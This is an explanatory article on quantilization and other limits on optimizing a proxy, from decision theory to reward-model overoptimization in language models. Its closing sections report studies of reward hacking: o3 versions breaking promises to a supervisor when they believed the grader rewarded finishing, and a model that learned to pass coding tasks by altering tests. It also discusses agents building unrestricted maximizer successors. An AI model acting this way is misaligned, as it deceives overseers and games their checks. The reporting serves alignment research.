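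3. They add a constant C that is large enough to prevent the error from being negative, so that Taylor's cost bound applies to it. If the agent's new distribution p makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, then E_p[−log φ(V(π) | π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q.
4. The agent considers every possible V that satisfies this inequality and chooses the p with the highest expected V in the worst case.

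An agent with a more reliable model has fewer possibilities to guard against, so it can use a smaller q. The best p is often a quantilizer, as in Taylor's game against an adversary, but it may leave out some of the highest-ranked policies if φ's estimates of them are too uncertain.

Gillen's approach shows how accurate U must be when q is small. Suppose that V lies between 0 and 1 and that U is wrong by at most 0.01 on average under γ. With q = 0.1, the average error among the actions the agent takes is at most 0.1. With q = 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. With a q of one in a billion, U's average error would have to be much smaller than a billionth for the limit to be useful.

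Bounds of this kind can also be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a system that recognizes handwritten digits, although the estimated error rate was 1.8 percent. Designers can get tighter bounds from held-out data, but only for situations like those in the data and for outcomes that people can judge.

Gillen accepts that the method would severely limit what an agent could do until people find much better ways to teach it V. Gillen has since said that most of their writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent their current views on how difficult alignment is.

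One reader of the post objected that almost any way of restraining an agent is the best answer to some worst-case problem, so the important question is which of those problems resembles the real one. Gillen saw a slight practical benefit in calculating q, because developers might be less tempted to lower a calculated value than one picked by hand.

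## Does the protection last over many decisions and into successor agents?

Taylor's bound covers a single choice from γ, but a trading agent makes a new choice every day. Suppose human traders buy a large block of one company's shares on a tenth of all days, whatever they did the day before. One purchase is harmless, but making it ten days in a row would corner the market. Human traders would do this by chance in one out of ten billion ten-day periods. If the purchase has the highest expected profit every day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it every day and corners the market.

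An agent that quantilizes each of T steps separately can make a whole sequence of actions up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it was under γ, because the limit of 1/q applies to each step and these factors multiply. With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Even a very mild agent with q = 0.5 can make a ten-step sequence about 1,000 times as likely.

### One draw for the whole plan

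The agent could instead treat a whole ten-day policy as one action and quantilize once. This makes any sequence at most ten times as likely as before, so the agent corners the market in at most one ten-day period in a billion.

The agent then can't be very selective on any one day. A factor of 10 spread evenly over ten days is about 1.26 per day, which an agent gets by keeping the top 79 percent of each day's actions. Over 1,000 days, it would have to keep the top 99.8 percent. It can save its selectivity for the few days that matter most, which suits a job with one critical decision. But to match the daily quantilizer's selectivity every day over ten days, it would need a q of one in ten billion for the whole policy, and the bound would be just as weak as before.

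Designers can do better if they know something about the hidden costs. Taylor considered a series of independent games, in which the costs simply add up and each day's cost depends only on that day's action. The single-decision bound then applies to each day, and adding up the days gives

E_Q[total cost] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[total cost].

If human traders cause $1 of hidden harm a day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $100 over ten days, compared with $10 for the humans. This bound fails for the cornered market because the harm on the tenth day depends on the nine purchases before it.

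Even when the bound holds, the total risk grows with the number of decisions. If people cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, a 1 percent quantilizer does so at most once in ten million. Over a million decisions, its chance of causing at least one disaster could be almost 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for people.

### Quantilal control

In April 2018 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to agents whose actions affect their later situation. She used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward and a hidden cost, and both add up over time.

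Here γ is a base policy that the designers supply. Write x_π(s) for the share of its time that an agent with policy π spends in state s, counting later steps for less than earlier ones. As in Taylor's game, the agent guards against an adversary whose hidden cost may average at most k per step under γ. This time the adversary puts all of it on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. The agent should therefore choose the policy that maximizes

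E_π[U] − k · maxₛ [x_π(s) / x_γ(s)],

where E_π[U] is its average reward per step. Kosoy calls such a policy quantilal.

For example, suppose that human operators keep a warehouse robot in the loading bay 1 percent of the time, and that k is 0.05 points. A policy that keeps the robot there 20 percent of the time, or 20 times as often, could lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 point per step to hidden costs. Copying the operators could lose only 0.05. If no other state's share grows by a larger factor, the new policy must raise the average reward by more than 0.95 points to have the better guarantee.

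Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy needs only the current state and the time to choose each action. If the weight given to rewards shrinks by a constant factor with each step, the policy needs only the state. It may have to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never has to do. She also showed that when the base policy depends only on the current state, the guaranteed reward per step approaches a limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A longer horizon therefore doesn't keep weakening the guarantee, whereas it does for an agent that quantilizes each step separately.

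Kosoy's follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives an algorithm. Its unknowns are v, the guaranteed value, and φ(s, a), the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. A computer looks for the highest v that satisfies these conditions:

- No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1.
- The shares are consistent with how the environment moves the agent between states.
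- The agent spends no time in states that γ never visits.
- For every state s that γ does visit, v is at most E_π[U] − k · x_π(s) / x_γ(s).

In state s, the agent then takes action a with probability φ(s, a) divided by the sum of φ over all actions in s. Finding φ is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. In that sense, finding a quantilal policy is not much harder than finding an optimal one.

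The method can handle the cornered market if the state records how many blocks the agent has bought. γ hardly ever reaches ten blocks, so the method would count an enormous possible harm against a policy that often does. But the designers have to know that the count matters. If the harm could depend on the exact order of past actions, the state must record all of them, and ten days with ten options each allow ten billion possible histories. The algorithm also requires advance knowledge of how the environment works.

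### Sampling states when some rewards are wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent that learns its environment by exploring. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in a few corrupt states the agent may observe a different number. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor.

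The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. It goes there and stays. It makes only one quantilized choice, so no factors multiply.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state, can remain in any of them, and has plenty of good ones to choose from. More exactly, at most a share δ of the states may have a true reward below δ, for every δ between 0 and 1. If a share ε of all states is corrupt, the agent's average true reward is then at least

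δ · (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, where ε is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most 6 percent of the maximum reward per step. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can lose almost all of the maximum reward, because it seeks the highest observed reward, which may be in a corrupt state.

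Exploration is a serious weakness of this design outside a simulation. The agent visits every state before it restricts itself, so it is safe only if no single visit can do lasting damage. Only the assumption that the agent can always leave a state rules out traps.

Most agents also can't earn their reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues show that the natural extension to these agents, sampling from the policies with the highest observed reward, can fail. If one corrupt state gives very high reward, thousands of policies may all collect their reward there and differ only in how they enter and leave it, so choosing randomly among them offers no protection. The same problem affects an agent that quantilizes once over whole policies if its γ gives every policy equal weight.

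They instead divide the rewarding states into separate groups, each of which supplies enough reward to support one policy. The agent picks a state at random and follows the policy for its group, so it favors policies that earn their reward in many places. This design also has a guarantee, but the guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The design is theoretical because the agent would first have to evaluate every fixed policy.

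Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning and softmax Q-learning are standard reinforcement learning methods, and softmax adds randomness to the choice of each action. The last row was calculated rather than measured in a test.

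| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did far better than the other agents when there were several goal tiles. Their results varied a great deal between runs, as expected, because each agent picks a tile once and may pick the corrupt one. The results for a single goal tile are odd. Empty tiles give a reward of only 0.1, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles. The threshold therefore shouldn't matter, and the average should be about 0.45. The agents with higher thresholds apparently ended up on the corrupt tile much more often than they would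 have by choosing evenly.

### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

The protection could also disappear in a single step if the agent hands its work to a maximizer. A satisficer may do this because the result passes its threshold. On Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote that the key idea in quantilizing is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a ..." or to build a more powerful optimizer. MIRI's announcement makes this conditional on γ marking delegation to a maximizer as bizarre. But in *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI write that they don't expect quantilizers to reliably build other quantilizers, or "tile", because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing.

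For the standard quantilizer, building a successor is an action like any other. If γ gives the ways of building a maximizer a combined probability of one in a million, a 1 percent quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. MIRI is right about an agent like this, at least for one decision. But γ might be based on what machine-learning engineers do, and they often write programs that search for the highest score. If 5 percent of their plans involve setting up a maximizer and these plans rank highest, a 5 percent quantilizer will set one up every time.

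Demski and Garrabrant are right that a successor that maximizes U will usually rank above one that keeps the restriction, because the ranking depends on how much U a successor is expected to achieve, not on how it makes decisions. Among the successors that γ allows, the agent therefore tends to favor those that have dropped the restriction. Only the rarity of such successors under γ limits this tendency.

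Rarity offers little protection against gradual change. Suppose that engineers halve q in a fifth of their upgrades because they want better results, and that a quantilizer with q = 0.2 imitates them when it upgrades itself. If halving q always raises expected U the most, the agent will do so at every upgrade. No single upgrade would look bizarre to an engineer, but after ten of them q is about 0.0002, and the agent can make an action about 5,000 times as likely as under γ, up from five times.

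Yudkowsky's more optimistic view fits the version he describes, which limits outcomes instead of actions. Suppose the chance of a galaxy full of pink cars would be one in a trillion if the agent did nothing. A 1 percent quantilizer of this kind can raise that chance to at most one in ten billion, whether it paints the cars itself or builds a machine to do so. It therefore can't build a maximizer that would make the outcome almost certain, even if building one is an ordinary action. It could still choose a successor that isn't a quantilizer, as long as the successor's effects stayed within the limit.

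To obey that limit, the agent has to foresee what its successor will do. *Embedded Agency* explains that this is difficult because an agent that builds something smarter than itself has to trust it without being able to predict exactly how it will act. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant knew of formal results on such trust only for limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers.

Repetition makes delegation more dangerous, because a maximizer, once built, may make all the later decisions. A quantilizer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one at each decision has a 63 percent chance of having done so after 10,000 decisions, compared with 1 percent for the people it imitates. Taylor's assumption that costs are independent across decisions can't hold here, since one choice determines how harmful all the later ones are.

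In Kosoy's model, designers could make "a maximizer is running" part of the state. The possible cost would then rise with the time the agent spent in states where one was running, even if each step towards those states was ordinary. The designers would still need to define a maximizer, which Yudkowsky found hard to do when he considered banning maximizers.

### Agents that carry a target

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies aspiration-based agents, which try to hit a target instead of doing as well as possible. Unlike a satisficer, such an agent aims for an expected total equal to a given number. An ordinary maximizer would usually overshoot that number, so it would make a poor replacement.

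*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes how such an agent can keep to its target over many steps. Before it starts, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each action, set a target as close to the current one as that action's range allows.
2. Choose one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
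3. Pick between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. Carry out the action and see which state results.
5. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

In the example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that gets there in time with probability two-thirds, or stay at home. At the market, it must buy either three or six apples. Taking the bus can therefore yield an average of 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot takes the bus and reaches the market, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can meet this target by buying three apples with 75 percent probability and six otherwise. Since it arrives only two-thirds of the time, its overall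 average is ⅔ · 3.75 = 2.5.

If the agent predicts its environment correctly and the original target is within reach, this procedure meets the target exactly, however many steps there are. But the guarantee covers only the measured total. A robot could meet the target by stealing apples, so the theorem does not limit hidden cost as the quantilizer's bound does.

A target for the average also permits terrible gambles. In an example from the same post, an AI has to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The algorithm is meant to prefer moderate actions, but it doesn't always avoid extremes. If the target lies outside the range of the action it picks, the agent behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. Designers can reduce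 this problem by replacing the highest and lowest totals with those of two more moderate policies.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. A user could ask for ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than one euro each. The agent picks one action freely, then mixes in others as needed to keep the expected totals within the permitted set. It gives the freely chosen action as much probability as possible, which leaves room for other safety rules.

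One such rule would favor actions close to a default policy learned from people, much as a quantilizer stays close to γ. Another would avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these rules, since each is an imperfect measure. They suggest choosing actions at random, with safer-looking ones more likely. Nobody has shown how much hidden harm this prevents, and unsafe ways to meet a target may be too common for random choice to avoid.

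Keeping to a target is harder for agents that have to learn their environment. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Clément Dumas and Heitzig (2023) tested neural-network versions of such agents on a repeated choice between slot machines, a small boat-racing game and an empty grid with an exit. The results were promising for the slot machines but fell short in more complex settings. Early errors in estimating the values of actions made training unstable, because an agent that rescales its target relies on those values, while a maximizer only needs to know which action is best.

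Dumas and Heitzig often got better results with a simpler rule that subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. This rule can set a target the agent cannot reach. In one of their examples, an agent with a target of 10 immediately receives 15 and has no way to lose the extra 5. A later version learned its upper and lower estimates separately, and with a million training steps its rescaling matched the simpler rule in the first two settings. It still did poorly on the empty grid.

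An agent can meet its target without being mild, as happened in one training run on the slot machines. Whatever target Dumas and Heitzig set, the agent began each episode with the actions that gave the most reward. It learned to avoid reward towards the end, which brought its average down to the target.

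## What language models show about selecting hard on a proxy

Developers of language models routinely select on a proxy, so their results can test arguments that used to rest on theorems and toy agents. People judge which of two answers is better, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgments. The reward model's score is the proxy U. Developers use it either to choose among finished answers, as in best-of-n sampling, or to train the language model further.

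### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The model that writes them is the base model, and it plays the part of γ.

No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. The procedure can return an answer y only if the base model writes y at least once in n attempts, and the probability of that is at most n · γ(y). Taylor's cost bound therefore holds with q = 1/n:

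E[c | best-of-n] ≤ n · E_γ[c].

Best-of-n uses this allowance less efficiently than a quantilizer does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 100, this factor is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A 1 percent quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1 percent by 100 and drops the rest. Best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 1 percent only 63 percent of the time, so its expected percentile is lower for the same guarantee, as Taylor's theorem implies.

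The bound applies to a single choice. Over repeated choices the factors of n multiply, as they did for the trading agent that quantilized every day.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

The other common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀, and choose the policy π that maximizes

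E[U | π] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the new model writes. A quantilizer limits the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y), whereas this penalty limits only the average of its logarithm. A few answers can therefore become enormously more likely while adding little to the penalty, provided that they stay rare.

Suppose the base model's scores have a heavy tail, so that the chance of a score above t is 1/t². It then scores above a million once in a trillion answers. A new model writes such an answer once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score is about 2,000 points higher, and the extreme answers are a billion times as likely, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02. Choosing the better of two base model answers gives a larger divergence, 0.19, but makes no answer more than twice as likely.

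In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any given average score within any positive limit on KL divergence. If the tail comes from errors in U and V itself has a light tail, such a policy can score very high yet be no more useful than the base model. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises V without limit.

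Bounding the score above and below removes the worst case. If all scores lie within a range of width w, the best policy under the penalty makes no answer more than e^(w/β) times as likely as it was under the original model. A quantilizer imposes the same kind of cap, but this one can be extremely high when β is small.

Heavy-tailed error can also undo the benefit of quantilizing if q can shrink without limit. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among answers above a threshold, which is equivalent to a quantilizer whose q falls as the threshold rises. When the error is independent of V and has a heavy enough tail, the agent's average V returns to the base model's, much as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results. At a fixed q, though, each answer is still at most 1/q times as likely as under the base model.

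The reward models of 2024 seem to have been fairly safe in this respect. Kwa and colleagues tested one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on random strings and on text from a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly bell-shaped, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for strings that would get undeservedly high scores from the larger model. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1 percent of answers would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. An agent that can edit the record of its own score may also have far better exploits than a model that can only write text.

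### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer is expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as V. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels and selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

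As they selected harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d · (α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, so it takes four times the KL divergence of the peak to lose everything. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If quality peaked at n = 150, a divergence of about 4, the curve would put the loss of the whole gain at a divergence of 16, or n of about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore slow to do serious damage. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so the figure of 24 million is an extrapolation.

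Larger reward models gave better results and were more resistant to over-selection. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any sooner, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion. Yudkowsky expects more capable optimizers to do worse, but this is a poor test of that because it compares only two model sizes, both too weak to deceive anyone. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

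Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training examples, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. This is a small-scale example of edge instantiation in which the neglected variable is the reader's time.

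More data pushes the peak back, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the base model's answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the ceiling set by the data is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Three hundred times as much data raises it by only a third. Since K is roughly log n, a developer with ten times the data can usefully increase n about tenfold at most.

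They checked the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. Each reward model's maximum gain grew with √(log M), and this relationship explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation. The proof assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve and is independent across answers. It sets an upper limit on what selection can achieve, but doesn't rule out selecting a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates.

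### Choosing when to stop

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best n. A developer collects a sample of answers with both their proxy scores and their true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile. Their program, HedgeTune, then looks for the n at which a further increase stops helping:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

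As an invented example, suppose true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and then falls in a straight line to zero at the top. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answer.

| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

HedgeTune would stop at n = 6. The quantilizer does better at its peak but worse past it, because it takes all its answers from the top of the ranking, where the proxy is wrong.

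In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for a top slice of them. They compared best-of-n with a softer version that picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). When the proxy was misleading only in the top 5 percent, the softer version with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning n or λ avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, it was best to use the base model without selection.

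They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, expected quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This is too strong. Suppose that, when answers are ranked by the proxy, the bottom 99 percent are good, the next 0.99 percent are bad, and the top 0.01 percent are good except for the top one in a million. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 99 percent of the time at n = 1, 9 percent at n = 1,000, 90 percent at n = 100,000 and almost never at n = 10 million. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, which may be common. But a developer who has found one peak in quality can't be sure what happens at a much larger n.

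The larger drawback is that somebody has to measure the true reward. In 2016, MIRI's agenda raised the same difficulty with early stopping. HedgeTune needs the measurements only once, and a slow, expensive evaluator can supply them. However, they reveal only flaws that appear in the sample. One of these experiments used 12,600 answers per prompt, which is plenty for choosing an n of 50 but would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in a million answers.

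### When the error is already common

A base model can also have faults that any selection will make worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and prompt editing in a calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies.

| Output | Share under γ | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
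| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates a, which the base model already produces half the time.

Wahi models training as the best policy under a KL penalty, which he gradually weakens. He models selection as best-of-n, with n up to 4,096, and prompt editing as a method that can shift probability only along one fixed feature of the outputs, and only up to a limit. The next table shows the true reward. Wahi's calculation didn't include a quantilizer, so the last row adds one using the same inputs.

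| Method | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weakening KL penalty | Rises to 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Ends at 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, ends at 0.10 | Ends at 0 |
| Bounded method | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |

With proxy A, restraint works as its supporters hope. The bounded method can't put all its probability on e, and the quantilizer gets most of its answers from c, though a quantilizer with q = 0.005 would choose e every time. Restraint hardly helps with proxy B. The quantilizer returns the worthless output a every time, and its guarantee still holds because a has only become twice as likely.

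Taylor's bound explains the difference. Under γ, proxy A overrates outputs by 0.02 on average and proxy B by 0.45. Quantilizing at q = 0.2 can multiply these errors by at most five, to 0.11 and 2.25, and the second limit guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. People may trust γ because the base model rarely does anything terrible, but they also need to know that U is roughly right about the things the base model does often. That is easy to check, because a fault in half of all answers will show up in the first few dozen, and a quantilizer's cap is most valuable against errors too rare to find this way.

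Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 percent to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Developers might try to remove unsafe answers from γ with a safety filter. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that draws N answers, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. In their toy example, 39 safe answers pass the filter for every unsafe one, but the scores of the unsafe ones vary much more. The system returns an unsafe answer about 2 percent of the time when N = 1 and 99.96 percent when N = 8,192.

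The effect was much smaller in real language models. Wachi and colleagues gave 714 harmful or adversarial prompts to a model with 7 billion parameters and drew 256 answers to each. At N = 1, 9.1 percent of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe according to a separate classifier. At N = 256, the figure was 13.4 percent with one reward model and 6.8 percent with another, although the answers and the filter were the same. In both cases, the system lacked a safe answer to choose only 1.6 percent of the time, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers.

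The bound on unsafe answers is useless here, since 256 times 9.1 percent is far above 100 percent. A guarantee would require a filter that let through unsafe answers much less often than once in 256. But nothing close to the worst case happened, and one reward model made the system safer. Wachi and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule that limits how far the final choice can concentrate on a few answers. With the second reward model, this rule returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, more often than plain best-of-256, because it made less use of a ranking that happened to be good.

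Their rule limits the average ratio between the new and old probabilities, which protects less against rare events than a quantilizer's limit on the largest ratio. If 1 percent of the filtered answers are unsafe, a limit of 10 on the average ratio allows up to 31 percent of choices to be unsafe, while a 10 percent quantilizer allows at most 10 percent.

### Agents that overshoot a bounded goal

Selecting among finished answers doesn't test how an agent pursues a goal for which both too much and too little are bad. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks with such goals, modeled on how an animal keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current levels and its reward, then decided how much to consume. The reward fell if a level moved away from its target in either direction. They ran ten trials of each task with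 GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target, but with two independent levels they often pushed one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the second target at step 28. From step 31 it consumed more at each step, starting with 15, 20 and 25 units and reaching 325 near the end. By then the second level was almost 11,000 units over its target, while the first was still within a few units of its own.

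In another task, the model could consume ten units per step across two goals, each with diminishing returns, so it did best by dividing the units between them. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced the two goals for a few steps, then put everything into the first from step 11 to the end. An explicit hint about balance helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure. In many trials the models behaved well at first, but once they went wrong they usually didn't recover.

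Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximization when confused, or copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The second explanation fits the runaway trial better, because the reward fell throughout and a model that was maximizing it would have stopped. These failures are therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's account of maximizers, but they do show that a goal with a ceiling doesn't ensure moderate behavior if the agent pursues it unreliably. Current models are much more capable, so these rates are not an estimate of how often they would fail.

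### Whether training makes models seek reward

A model that aims for a high score is more worrying than one whose behavior merely drifts. Training need not produce such a model if, as some argue, reward only strengthens the tendencies that led to it. It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether training has produced one, because a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do the job act alike as long as the grader rewards good work.

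In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved.

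They then gave the models a coding task that they couldn't finish without a certain editing tool, but that also required them to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was usually honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty and dishonest when it thought otherwise. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong in some tests and uncertain in others.

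Training that rewards cheating made the models' behavior depend more on what they believed the grader preferred. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks where it learned to pass by altering the tests. When Højmark and colleagues reversed this model's beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred, its behavior shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

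The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Still, the result counts against any confident claim that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward, though it doesn't show that they search for the highest possible reward, as a maximizer would. A model can act on its prediction of what its grader will reward without searching for strange new ways to earn that reward.

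This matters for the choice of γ, because the models that developers now sample from have usually been trained with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the model that generates it. If that model already breaks its promises 87 percent of the time when it predicts that doing so will be rewarded, this limit doesn't protect against broken promises. A model trained only to imitate human text is closer to what Taylor intended, but it is also less capable.
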